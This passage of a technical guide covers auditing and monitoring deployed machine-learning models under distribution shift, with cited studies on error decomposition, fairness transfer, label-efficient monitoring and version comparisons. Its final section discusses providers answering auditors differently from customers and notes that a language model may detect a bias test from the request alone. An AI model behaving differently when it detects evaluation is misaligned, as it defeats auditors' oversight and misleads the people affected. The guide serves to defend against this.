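Suppose the second hospital also treats children, and the model gets 40% of them wrong. The first hospital never treated children, so there is no earlier error rate to compare, and nobody can tell whether the relation between inputs and outcomes changed for children or whether the model would have failed on them at the first hospital too. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a change in this relation is ill-defined when two populations contain different kinds of cases, and it proposes a replacement.

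Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, handle the problem with a method called DISDE. It compares error rates on an imaginary shared population, made up mostly of the kinds of cases that are common at both sites. If *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are how common the inputs *x* are at the old and new sites, their weight in the shared population is proportional to

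*p*(*x*) × *q*(*x*) ÷ [*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)]

This is zero for any case that occurs at only one site. Let *R*₀(*x*) be the average error for inputs *x* at the old site and *R*₁(*x*) the average error for the same inputs at the new one. The total change in error is then the sum of three terms.

| Term | What a large value suggests | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Average *R*₀ in the shared population minus average *R*₀ at the old site | The new site has more of the hard cases that the old site also had | Retrain on the old data, weighted to resemble the new site |
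| Average of *R*₁ − *R*₀ in the shared population | The relation between inputs and outcome has changed | Find a missing input, or collect new labels and retrain |
| Average *R*₁ at the new site minus average *R*₁ in the shared population | The model does badly on cases that were rare or absent at the old site | Collect labelled data on those cases |

In the example without children, the shared population is 68% easy cases, and the terms are 1.76, 3.17 and 4.57 points. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two mix terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so a small difference between them may mean little.

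With many inputs, *p* and *q* are hard to estimate directly. DISDE avoids this as follows:

1. Calculate the model's average error at each site.
2. Train a classifier to predict, from the inputs alone, which site a case came from.
3. Weight each old case by the probability that it came from the new site, and each new case by the probability that it came from the old one. Adjust these probabilities if one sample is larger.
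4. Recalculate the average error at each site with these weights.
5. Subtract to get the three terms.

The auditor needs inputs, model outputs and labels from both sites, but not the model's code. The new site needs enough labels to test a model, far fewer than it would need to train one. The old site's records can be harder to get, because often only the provider has them.

### Three changes with a known cause

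Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that use US census data to predict whether someone has a job. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew what the method should find.

| Training data | Tested on | Accuracy | Main cause found | Remedy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, education left out | Maryland | 61% | Changed relation | Add education as an input | 70% |
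| Only people aged 25 or under | All ages | 66% | Unfamiliar cases | Collect data on all ages | 73% |
| All ages, but too many young people | All ages | 69% | Change in mix, more of it in familiar cases | Reweight the training data | 80% |

The first row shows how easily the phrase "changed relation" can mislead. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and education affects employment. The model had no information on education, so people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. The apparent change in relation came from a different mix of education levels. Checking for a missing input is worthwhile because adding one can cost much less than collecting enough labels in Maryland to train a new model.

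A remedy for one cause of lost accuracy can also make another worse. Cai and colleagues examined a method for classifying satellite images that makes the model's internal features look alike in old and new images. The method reduced the loss of accuracy from the change in the mix of images, but increased the loss from the changed relation between features and land use. Overall, the model was no more accurate on the new images than one trained in the ordinary way.

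### Finding the subgroup that lost most

Even a small fall in overall accuracy, such as from 85% to 83%, could come mostly from one subgroup. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage framework called SHIFT for finding such subgroups.

The first stage tests whether the change in mix has reduced any subgroup's accuracy by more than a tolerance, then runs the same test for the changed relation. The two changes may affect different people. The auditor chooses the tolerance and the minimum subgroup size in advance. SHIFT searches part of the records for the worst-affected subgroup and tests it on the rest, because a subgroup chosen for its bad results will look bad in those same records even if the results were due to chance.

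If the first stage finds a subgroup, the second stage looks for a few inputs that could explain the loss of accuracy. For each candidate set of inputs, it estimates how accuracy would have changed if only those inputs had shifted. It rejects the set if a significant loss remains unexplained in any subgroup. A set that passes is only a possible explanation, and a wrong one can easily pass when data are scarce.

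In one test, researchers took a model that predicts hospital readmission from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. They used about 7,000 records from each. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new hospital's records. The number of earlier emergency visits was the leading candidate for both kinds of shift. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected it, the change in mix no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. Retraining would have been the wrong first step, since the fault was in the data fed to the model.

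In the second test, a model that predicts who has public health insurance was 13.7 points less accurate in Louisiana than in Nebraska, where it was trained. SHIFT traced the loss to demographic inputs. Updating the model only for those inputs and the affected subgroup raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 from retraining it for everyone. The confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so the targeted update may not be better.

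SHIFT can also miss real problems. In simulations with samples of 8,000 cases, it detected a changed relation confined to one subgroup only 56% of the time, though this was better than the two older tests it was compared with. It detected a change in mix 94% of the time.

### An order for the checks

Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, arranges similar checks in a fixed order so that lenders don't rebuild a model that still works. Lenders often judge a credit score by its KS statistic, which is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the share of bad borrowers and the share of good borrowers who score below that cut-off.

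1. Resample the records from both periods. Continue only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the fall in KS lies beyond the lender's limit.
2. Remove products that the lender offered in only one of the periods, and reweight the rest to the current product mix.
3. If the remaining fall is still beyond the limit, reweight the old borrowers to resemble the current ones.
4. Treat whatever is left as deterioration of the model itself.

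The first step is easy to forget, but it keeps the auditor from trying to explain a drop that is only noise. The last step is weaker because, as the Maryland example shows, the remainder can come from an input that nobody recorded. The lender may then need that input more than a new model. Wang has tested the framework only in simulations.

### When one group's base rate changes

A gap between groups can also appear without any change in the model or in how it treats a given person. Suppose a model has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both group A and group B, and the base rate then doubles in group B.

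| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 67% | 84% |
| Group A's impact ratio | | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Group A's selection rate is unchanged, but its impact ratio is now well below the four-fifths threshold. An auditor who saw only the two impact ratios might conclude that the provider had changed the model in a way that disadvantaged group A.

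Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove which measures survive such a change. Each group's true-positive rate, false-positive rate and AUC stay the same, so a model with equal error rates keeps them. Selection rates and positive predictive values generally change. A group's selection rate rises by TPR − FPR for each point that its base rate rises, here 0.7 points. Two groups with equal selection rates can therefore keep them only if

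rise in A's base rate × (TPR − FPR in A) = rise in B's base rate × (TPR − FPR in B)

or if the model is useless and has TPR = FPR in both groups. In the example, both base rates would have to rise by the same number of points.

The result assumes that within each group, people with the same outcome have the same mix of inputs as before. This is plausible if a disease spreads more widely but looks the same in those who have it. It is less plausible if doctors start to count milder cases, because the typical patient with the diagnosis changes. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) gives updated diagnostic criteria as an example of a shift that meets the assumption, but they meet it only if the newly included patients resemble the earlier ones.

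Under this assumption, an auditor can estimate group B's new base rate without any new labels, as (38 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) = 40%. But the selection rate would also be 38% if the base rate had stayed at 20% and the false-positive rate, the share of unqualified members selected, had risen from 10% to 27.5%. Selection rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the auditor needs at least a sample of fresh labels from group B.

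### Shifts that fit no simple kind

In real hospitals, several things usually change together. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions from 12,024 US cases and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 points in the US data and 12.86 points in the Colombian data.

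To find out why, they first drew a diagram of what causes what: age and sex affect which conditions people have, and all of these affect the photographs. They then tested each part for differences between the countries, after reweighting the cases to match on its causes. All three parts differed:

- The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40.
- At the same age and sex, three of the conditions were significantly more or less common.
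- Photographs of the same condition in similar patients differed too. For one condition in older women, the median number of photographs per case was five in Colombia and three in the United States.

The last difference breaks the assumption behind the theorem, so even equal error rates had no guarantee of surviving the move.

In a second study, Schrouff and colleagues used records from a Boston hospital to predict which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. They trained the model on 80% of 17,641 patients from general units, then applied it to 10,442 patients from cardiac units. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit, but its direction reversed. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups for whom the model was less accurate in the general units and more accurate in the cardiac units. The patients' age, sex, other illnesses and treatments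 all differed between the units, and the data did not include the reason for admission, which probably drives most of these differences.

The researchers then adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units. This reduced the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8 but widened it to 11.4 in the cardiac units, where a provider applying the same fix would have made the model less fair.

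The diagnosis relies on the researchers' diagram, which could be wrong, and on comparisons of averages, which can miss other differences.

### Whether fairness carries over to another hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, tested how common such failures are. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, training method and protected attribute, then tested them on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a much less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in 3 more the relation was positive but weak.

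Yang and colleagues split a change in a gap by group:

gap at new site = gap at old site + change in group 1's rate − change in group 2's rate

They applied this to a model trained at Stanford to identify X-rays with no sign of disease. A false positive here means telling a sick patient that nothing is wrong. The false-positive rates of women and men differed by 0.1 percentage points at Stanford and by 3.2 in Boston. The rate in Boston was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, so the auditor should look for what differs in the women's X-rays or diagnoses. The formula requires only each group's error rates at both sites, but it can't identify the cause.

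These models are old, but newer work suggests one common cause is a shared threshold that affects groups differently. In the 2026 study of 117 chest X-ray models, Lotfinia and colleagues found that racial groups with fewer false positives often had more missed disease as well. Among Boston patients under 40, the threshold was in effect stricter for Hispanic patients than for White patients. When a given finding was absent, the models wrongly flagged a median of 13% of X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28% from White patients. But they also detected only 50% of real findings in Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in White patients.

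Training on racially balanced images didn't reduce the gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group and hospital before retraining, though they didn't test this remedy. A separate threshold for each racial group would also make race an input to the decision, which the law may restrict.

Pooling data from different hospitals can lead an auditor to misdiagnose the problem. In the pooled data, 40 of the 117 models seemed to rank patients significantly better in some racial groups than in others, but none did within either hospital. Counting X-rays instead of patients can also mislead, because several images of one person are not independent evidence. When the researchers shuffled race at random among patients, tests that counted images still found a "significant" gap in false positives 52% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

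A provider might try to prevent such gaps when it builds the model. Yang and colleagues found that the models whose internal features revealed least about patients' demographics had smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than the models with the smallest gaps in Boston. A provider can remove demographic information by making the features look alike across whole groups, but *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* proves that a change in one group's base rate can undo this match. If the provider instead makes the groups' features look alike among people with the same outcome, the match survives such a change, under the same assumption as Asiaee and Aryan's theorem.

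### Gaps that change over the years

A model's fairness can also change at the site where it has always run. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records of 1.74 million operations on US veterans. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then measured performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The accuracy gap between women and men grew for all three outcomes. For pneumonia, accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for White patients.

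They also tested versions that they recalibrated whenever overall calibration got worse. Recalibration brought the accuracy gap between women and men almost back to its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for death, and made no difference to it for pneumonia. It also didn't close the racial gap in the pneumonia model, although accuracy improved for both groups. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* reports a similar result for a model of prolonged opioid use. Retraining raised the AUC, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients and for people with other severe illnesses.

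Calibration in the pneumonia model shows why an auditor should report each group's figures as well as the gap between groups. Without updates, the calibration gap between women and men narrowed over the years, but only because predictions for men got worse while those for women stayed about the same. Updating the model improved calibration more for men, who had 91% of the operations, so in later years the gap was larger with updates than without them. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the model without updates, even though its predictions had become less accurate for men and had not improved for women.

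## Monitoring a model after deployment

The study of veterans' operations found widening gaps by reviewing ten years of past records. A deployer needs to notice such a change while the model is in use, usually with few or no recent labels.

### Why alarms on changed inputs mislead

Many monitoring systems compare recent inputs with the original ones and raise an alarm when they differ. Inputs are available immediately and for free, but a change in them is weak evidence of whether the model makes more mistakes. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) trained a model to read handwritten digits and then altered the test images. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzag lines over them did not consistently raise the error rate above the tolerated level. Moving the digits within the image did, although a person would probably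 find those images the easiest to read.

A harmful change can also leave the inputs looking the same, as when the employer in the hiring example replaces its accounting software.

An alarm also doesn't show what needs fixing. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them will leave. If a failed join between two database tables sets activity counts to zero, recorded activity also falls, but nobody has become more likely to leave. The service may need to retrain the model in the first case and repair the database in the second.

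Monitoring should track the model's error, both overall and for each group. Alarms that signal a change in the inputs are still a useful reason to collect labels sooner.

### When labels keep arriving

Podkopaev and Ramdas give a method for tracking error when at least some true outcomes arrive, even if they arrive late.

1. Test the model on labelled cases from the original population and calculate an upper confidence bound on its error.
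2. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
3. Each time new labels arrive, recalculate the average error since launch and a lower confidence bound on it.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound on current error exceeds the upper bound on original error plus the tolerance.

Step 3 uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds wide enough to hold at all times simultaneously, because checking an ordinary confidence bound repeatedly would raise the chance of a false alarm. If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs and whatever kind of shift occurs.

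Using the upper bound makes the alarm slower. In one of their simulations, with 1,000 original cases, the bound was about 2.5 points above the measured error. For a model with a measured error of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm threshold would then be 17.5%, so an error that rose to 17% and stayed there would probably never set off the alarm.

Averaging since launch causes a further delay. If a model makes errors in 10% of its first 10,000 labelled cases and its error rate then jumps to 25%, the average since launch takes another 5,000 labelled cases to reach 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a remedy: starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any one of the tests does. This no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, but it does guarantee a minimum average wait before one. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that wait is at least 1,000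 steps.

The same method works for one group's false-positive or false-negative rate. An auditor who runs ten such monitors can keep the overall chance of a false alarm to 5% by allowing each monitor a 0.5% chance. If a group accounts for one label in twenty, collecting a given number of labels for that group will take about twenty times as long as collecting the same number from the whole population.

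Small but persistent gaps between groups need a different rule. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Amazon's SageMaker Clarify judges each period separately, and alerts the user when that period's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. A CUSUM monitor adds up the excesses instead:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this month's gap − tolerance)

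With a tolerance of 5 points, monthly gaps of 6, 7, 6, 8 and 7 points give a running total excess of 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9 points. If the alarm level is 8, the monitor raises an alarm in the fifth month. If each monthly figure has a margin of error of 4 points, no single month would have raised an alarm, because no gap exceeds the tolerance by more than 3 points. A lower alarm level catches real changes sooner but produces more false alarms. *KAISEN*, which applies CUSUM to error-rate gaps in clinical models, therefore reports both the average time to a false alarm and the delay in detecting a real change. It presents this as a first attempt, well short of a validated clinical tool.

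### When there are only a few labels

Most deployers can label only a small share of cases. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to predict the correct answer for every case. They estimate the deployed model's error rate from how often it disagrees with these predictions, and use the labelled cases to measure how far off that estimate is.

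A model might have an estimated error of 10% on 10,000 unlabelled cases. On 200 labelled cases, its estimated error is 9% but its true error is 12%, so the estimate is 3 points too low. Adding those 3 points to the 10% gives a corrected estimate of 13%. The labels alone would have given 12%, because the labelled sample happened to contain slightly easier cases.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled cases. The standard error of the 10% is only 0.3 points. The standard error of the 3-point correction depends on how often the estimated and true errors disagree. If the second model missed 8 real errors and reported 2 that were not errors, it is

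√[(0.05 − 0.03²) ÷ 200] = 1.6 points

where 0.05 is the share of labelled cases on which they disagree. The 95% interval is then about 9.9% to 16.1%. With the labels alone it would be 7.5% to 16.5%, so the guesses are worth about as much as another 200 labels. A million more unlabelled cases would hardly narrow the interval further. (These intervals are for a single check. A monitor needs the wider kind that holds at all times.)

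Poor guesses can make the result worse than using labels alone. If none of the 18 errors guessed by the second model had been among the 24 real ones, the margin would have been about 6 points either way instead of 3. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the guesses by a weight that shrinks towards zero when guessed and true errors are unrelated. They calculate the weight only from earlier data, because choosing it using the current cases would invalidate the guarantee against false alarms.

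In their tests, the combined monitor raised the alarm slightly earlier than the labels-only monitor. They gradually added noise to images, with one labelled and fifteen unlabelled cases at each step. The average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800, while a monitor without labels raised none during the test. For a language model that answered questions, the average error passed the limit at step 280, and the combined and labels-only monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530. A more accurate second model shortened the delay. These tests allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, and a lower probability would delay every alarm.

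An auditor who has scores from several models for the same task can use them with unlabelled cases to estimate performance more accurately from a few labels. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, fit a statistical model of how all the scores relate to the true answer, using 20 to 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Their performance estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates from labels alone. The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, so last year's labels are unsuitable if the population has since changed. It may also help less with successive versions of one product, which are likely to share mistakes.

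### When there are no labels

Two families of methods estimate current error without any recent labels, and each replaces the labels with an assumption.

Reweighting the old labelled cases to match the current mix is valid only if the relation between inputs and outcome is unchanged and the old data contain every kind of case that now occurs. In the two-hospital example, reweighting would not reveal the model's higher error rate on hard cases.

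Data faults break the same assumption. Leest and colleagues tested this with the subscriber model by making users less active, simulating a failed join that set activity to zero for half of them, and doing both. They compared reweighting with optimal transport, which pairs each new case with a similar old one and assumes the outcome stayed the same even though the inputs changed. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1.

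| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

After the failed join, reweighting did worse than assuming nothing had happened. It treated active users whose recorded activity was zero as inactive.

Leest and colleagues therefore separate the effects of data faults from those of population change. They use the system's logs to find which operation failed and for what share of cases, reproduce that fault in the old labelled data, and reweight the data using only inputs that the fault didn't affect. Then they run the model on the altered records. When data were missing and the population had also changed, their estimates of the subscriber model's accuracy were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for reweighting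 alone. The researchers simulated the faults and assumed that the logs had identified them correctly. An outside auditor would need those logs from the deployer as well as query access.

The method can also rank repairs. In a simulated twelve-week run, a failed join affected many users in week 6, but repairing it would have improved the model very little. A changed payment code mattered more. In week 8, however, the method missed a sharp deterioration that the simulated faults had not caused. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled in a week, and the labels needed to detect the problem took 37 days to arrive.

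Confidence-based methods estimate a model's error from its own confidence scores. If a model is 90% confident in its decisions on average, the estimated error is 10%. This assumes that the scores stay calibrated on new cases, but a model can be very confident about cases unlike any it has seen. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that such methods tend to understate the true error after a shift. Better calibration helps. On one set of altered images in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), performance estimates based on raw confidence were off by about 40 points on average, compared with 8.5 for the best method.

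Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the first one errs, then track the share of cases it flags. The second model needn't be accurate if it mostly ranks bad errors above small ones. In their tests, usually no more than a quarter of the flagged cases were false, but sometimes as many as 40% were. The limit on false alarms holds only if wrongly flagged cases don't become more common after launch, which nobody can check without labels. It also doesn't guarantee that a change will be detected. If cases that used to be easy become hard while looking the same, the second model will still not flag them.

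### Why some labels are unavoidable

Without new labels, no method can close this gap if the shift may be of any kind. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the employer in each of two worlds, and the model invites the 300 who list the old accounting package. In the first world 240 of the 300 are qualified, and in the second only 60 are. The applications, the scores and last year's labels are identical in both, so a method without new labels has to give the same estimate of the model's error rate in each. The true error rates differ by 18 points, so the estimate is wrong by at least 9 points in at least one world. A million more applications wouldn't help, because they too would be the same in both worlds.

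Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* for models that return a list of plausible answers, such as possible diagnoses. Without new labels, a rule that is reliable for every diagnosis in both worlds must return needlessly long lists in one of them. The result doesn't rule out label-free methods when there is good reason to assume, say, a pure covariate shift, because that assumption excludes one of the two worlds before the auditor looks at any data.

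They also calculate how many labels their method needs. If its lists must contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time for each of ten diagnoses, with 95% confidence for all ten together, it needs at least 57 labelled cases of each. With fewer cases of a diagnosis, every list has to include that diagnosis. If a diagnosis occurs in 1% of patients, finding 57 cases by random sampling takes about 5,700 labels. Halving the accepted error in the cut-offs takes roughly four times as many cases.

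### When the provider updates the model

An update to a model can invalidate an earlier audit. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask which updates leave an audited gap in selection rates unchanged. Earlier work required the new version to give the same answers as the old one on the audit cases, which in effect bans any real change. Ajarra and Basu instead have the provider declare what kinds of model it may switch to, and the auditor identifies those with the same gap. They prove that this is impossible for some unlimited families of models. Few providers are likely to declare their plans to an outsider, so the practical course is to run the old and new versions on the same cases before the switch.

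The comparison should include people who seem unaffected by the update. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) compared adding laboratory results with retraining on the old inputs for models that predict which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. They used 78,475 visits at one hospital and 100,000 at another. With the new data, the top 20% of patients by risk included more of those later admitted. But it included only 4.2% of the admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining. At the second hospital the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

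The untested patients lost their places mainly because others now scored higher, not because anything new was known about them. The loss occurred in every racial, age, sex and insurance group examined, so a standard fairness audit comparing those groups could have missed it. Separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results reversed most or all of the loss and barely reduced overall performance.

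### How reliable comparisons between versions are

When a provider claims that its updates have narrowed a gap between groups, an auditor can keep the original version frozen, run both versions on the same labelled cases in each period, and subtract the frozen version's gap from the updated one's. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) shows that this check can fail even with good data.

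The size of a gap can't be negative, so sampling error can bias the estimate. Even if two groups have the same true-positive rate, a sample will nearly always show some difference, and counting it as positive in either direction makes the average estimated gap larger than zero. In their example, the frozen version has a rate of 50% in both groups and the updated one has 50% and 55%, so updating widened the gap by 5 points. With 500 relevant cases from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, the frozen version's estimated gap is 2 points on average, so the audit would report an increase of about 3 points instead of 5. With 25 and 100 cases, it would report less than 1 point.

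Averaging over more periods leaves this bias in place and narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. With ten periods of the larger size, a standard 95% interval contained the true change in only 12% of simulated audits, although more than half of the audits still detected that the gap had grown.

The choice of interval matters too. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits with 1,250 cases per period and counted a change of more than half a point as a reduction or an increase. They used two common bootstrap intervals, both calculated by resampling the audit data thousands of times. The percentile interval takes the middle 95% of the results, and the basic interval flips that range around the original estimate, so both have the same width.

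| Interval | Contained the true change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |

The basic interval gave nearly five times as many correct conclusions as the percentile interval, but about one in ten of its conclusions was wrong, compared with one in 27 for the percentile interval. Thirteen of its errors were findings of a reduction that had not happened. A provider who could choose the interval after seeing the data could therefore turn an inconclusive audit into a favourable result. These were simulations of simple models, and neither interval was better in every setting, so the method should be fixed and justified beforehand.

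The auditor should also set how much weight each case gets. In an example using US census data on employment, updating the model appeared to reduce the gap in false-positive rates by 0.7 points when every record counted equally, but to increase it by 0.5 points when each record was weighted by the number of people it represented. Under both weightings, the false-positive rate for Black people was higher with the updated models than with the frozen one. As with the veterans' pneumonia model, an audit should therefore report each group's rates alongside the gap.

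### A monitoring plan

A written monitoring plan is worth having because regulators may not require one. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the older US guidance for banks on 17 April. The attached *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it. An auditor who wants monitoring to continue after the audit should get the deployer to agree to it in a contract.

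Most of the labelling budget should go on a random sample of all cases, including people the model rejected. The deployer can sample small groups more heavily if it records each person's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. The people who assign labels should not see the model's scores, because the scores can influence their labels. The number of labels to buy each week depends on how long the deployer can tolerate a fault. An ordinary one-sided test with 80% power needs about 340 labels to show that an error rate of 20% is above a limit of 15%, and a monitor that anyone can check at any time needs more. Collecting them takes at least 17 weeks at 20 labels a week, or at least four weeks at 85 a week, plus the time each outcome takes to become known.

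The deployer can run the error monitor every time a label arrives, because its guarantee holds even when it is checked that often. Checks on inputs and data faults can run daily. Measuring gaps between groups requires enough cases in each period for the results to be meaningful, so most deployers will need to do it monthly or quarterly. Before each update goes live, the deployer should compare the old and new versions on the same cases, which means keeping the old version in working order.

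One named person at the deployer should have the authority to switch the model off without the provider's consent. The auditor should receive the alarms directly, because a deployer that depends on the model has a reason to explain them away.

| Signal | First response |
|---|---|
| Inputs changed or a data operation failed | Check the logs, repair any fault, label an extra random sample |
| Estimated error above the limit, but the confidence bound is not | Buy more labels; have people review the decisions that could do most harm |
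| Lower confidence bound above the limit, overall or for one group | Suspend the model for the people affected and look for the cause |
| Labels stop arriving | Treat this as an alarm after a fixed number of days |

**When to suspend.** Suspending a model helps only if its replacement is better. The deployer should choose the replacement in advance, whether an older version, a simple rule or a person, and measure its error on the same labelled cases. If a sepsis model's alerts get worse but the ward would otherwise have none, it may be right to keep them and warn staff that they are less reliable. A lender that can send applications to a loan officer has less reason to wait for the lower bound to cross the limit, and could agree to suspend automatic refusals as soon as the estimate itself crosses it.

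## Confirming that the audited model is the deployed one, and reporting the result

An auditor who queries a model assumes that the same model is making decisions about real people. But a provider may answer an auditor differently from how it answers customers. The models or data can also differ without any intent to deceive, because providers update models and make mistakes when they export data. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of polarization on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice, and another case in which the company gave researchers faulty data.

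### Safeguards and their limits

| Safeguard | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare audit answers with decisions real people received | People willing to share the decision and everything they submitted | Volunteers may be untypical; a mismatch may come from an update or the deployer's settings |
| Rescore past cases | Logged inputs and scores, and a working copy of the version that produced them | Whether the logs are complete |
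| Fix and record the version | The provider's agreement not to change the model during the audit | Whether customers' answers come from that version |
| Send queries that look like ordinary use | Access as a customer, and realistic cases | Whether the provider recognised them anyway |
| Pool several auditors' evidence | Auditors with different real cases who count in the same way | Whether every auditor reports honestly |
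| Cryptographic proof | The provider's cooperation and special software | Whether the deployer followed the model's output, and whether the target was right |

Comparing answers with real decisions doesn't need the provider's help. The auditor collects rejection letters and the applications behind them, submits the same applications and counts the mismatches. If a share *s* of the audit answers differ from what customers get, the chance that *k* random comparisons reveal at least one mismatch is

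1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

Sixty comparisons have a 95% chance of revealing a mismatch if the audited and deployed models answer 5% of cases differently, but only a 26% chance if they differ on 0.5%. Even a 0.5% difference can matter, because in an audit of 400 cases split equally between two groups, it amounts to two answers, which can change the gap between the groups by 1 percentage point. If the model's answers vary at random, submitting the same cases repeatedly, as in matched-pair tests, shows how many mismatches to expect even if the model is the same.

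When rescoring past cases, the auditor should choose the cases and include some obtained directly from applicants, so that the check doesn't depend only on the provider's logs.

The usual way to record a version is with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. The record should cover the model, the cut-off, the settings and any filters, since any of these can change a decision. An auditor with only query access can submit the same cases at the start, middle and end of the audit and see whether the answers change. On a platform, the content changes too, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that audits started a few days apart can reach different findings because different videos have become popular.

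*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) reports that regulators often can't disguise their queries because current practice requires them to notify platforms in advance. Journalists and researchers are freer to disguise theirs, although a language model may detect a bias test from the request alone.

### Pooling evidence when some auditors may be dishonest

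One hospital or employer rarely has enough varied cases for a good audit, and privacy law may stop it from sharing them. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), each auditor queries the model with its own cases and shares only four counts: how many cases it submitted from each of two groups, and how many in each group got a favourable answer. Adding up the counts gives the same gap between the groups as one audit of all the cases. The combined result can therefore hide a gap at a single hospital, just as pooling jobs can.

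A single auditor working for the provider could report false counts, so the auditors report in rounds, and each new report is compared with the same auditor's earlier ones. A report that differs from them by *S* standard deviations gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + *S*)², so a difference of three standard deviations reduces its weight to a sixteenth. Comparing auditors with each other would penalise an honest hospital with unusual patients.

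The researchers tested this on a language model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies, with 20 honest auditors and up to 19 dishonest ones. The weighting cut the share of audits that wrongly passed the model as fair from 97% to 3%. The hardest case was a gap of 6.3 points, just outside the tolerance of 5. With nearly half the auditors dishonest, 20% of those audits still gave the wrong verdict. Every model tested was unfair, so the results don't show how often the method would wrongly fail a fair one.

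The method also assumes that someone has approved the auditors, that dishonest auditors don't coordinate, that the honest auditors' cases together represent the population, and that the provider answers auditors as it would any customer.

### Using prior knowledge to spot implausible answers

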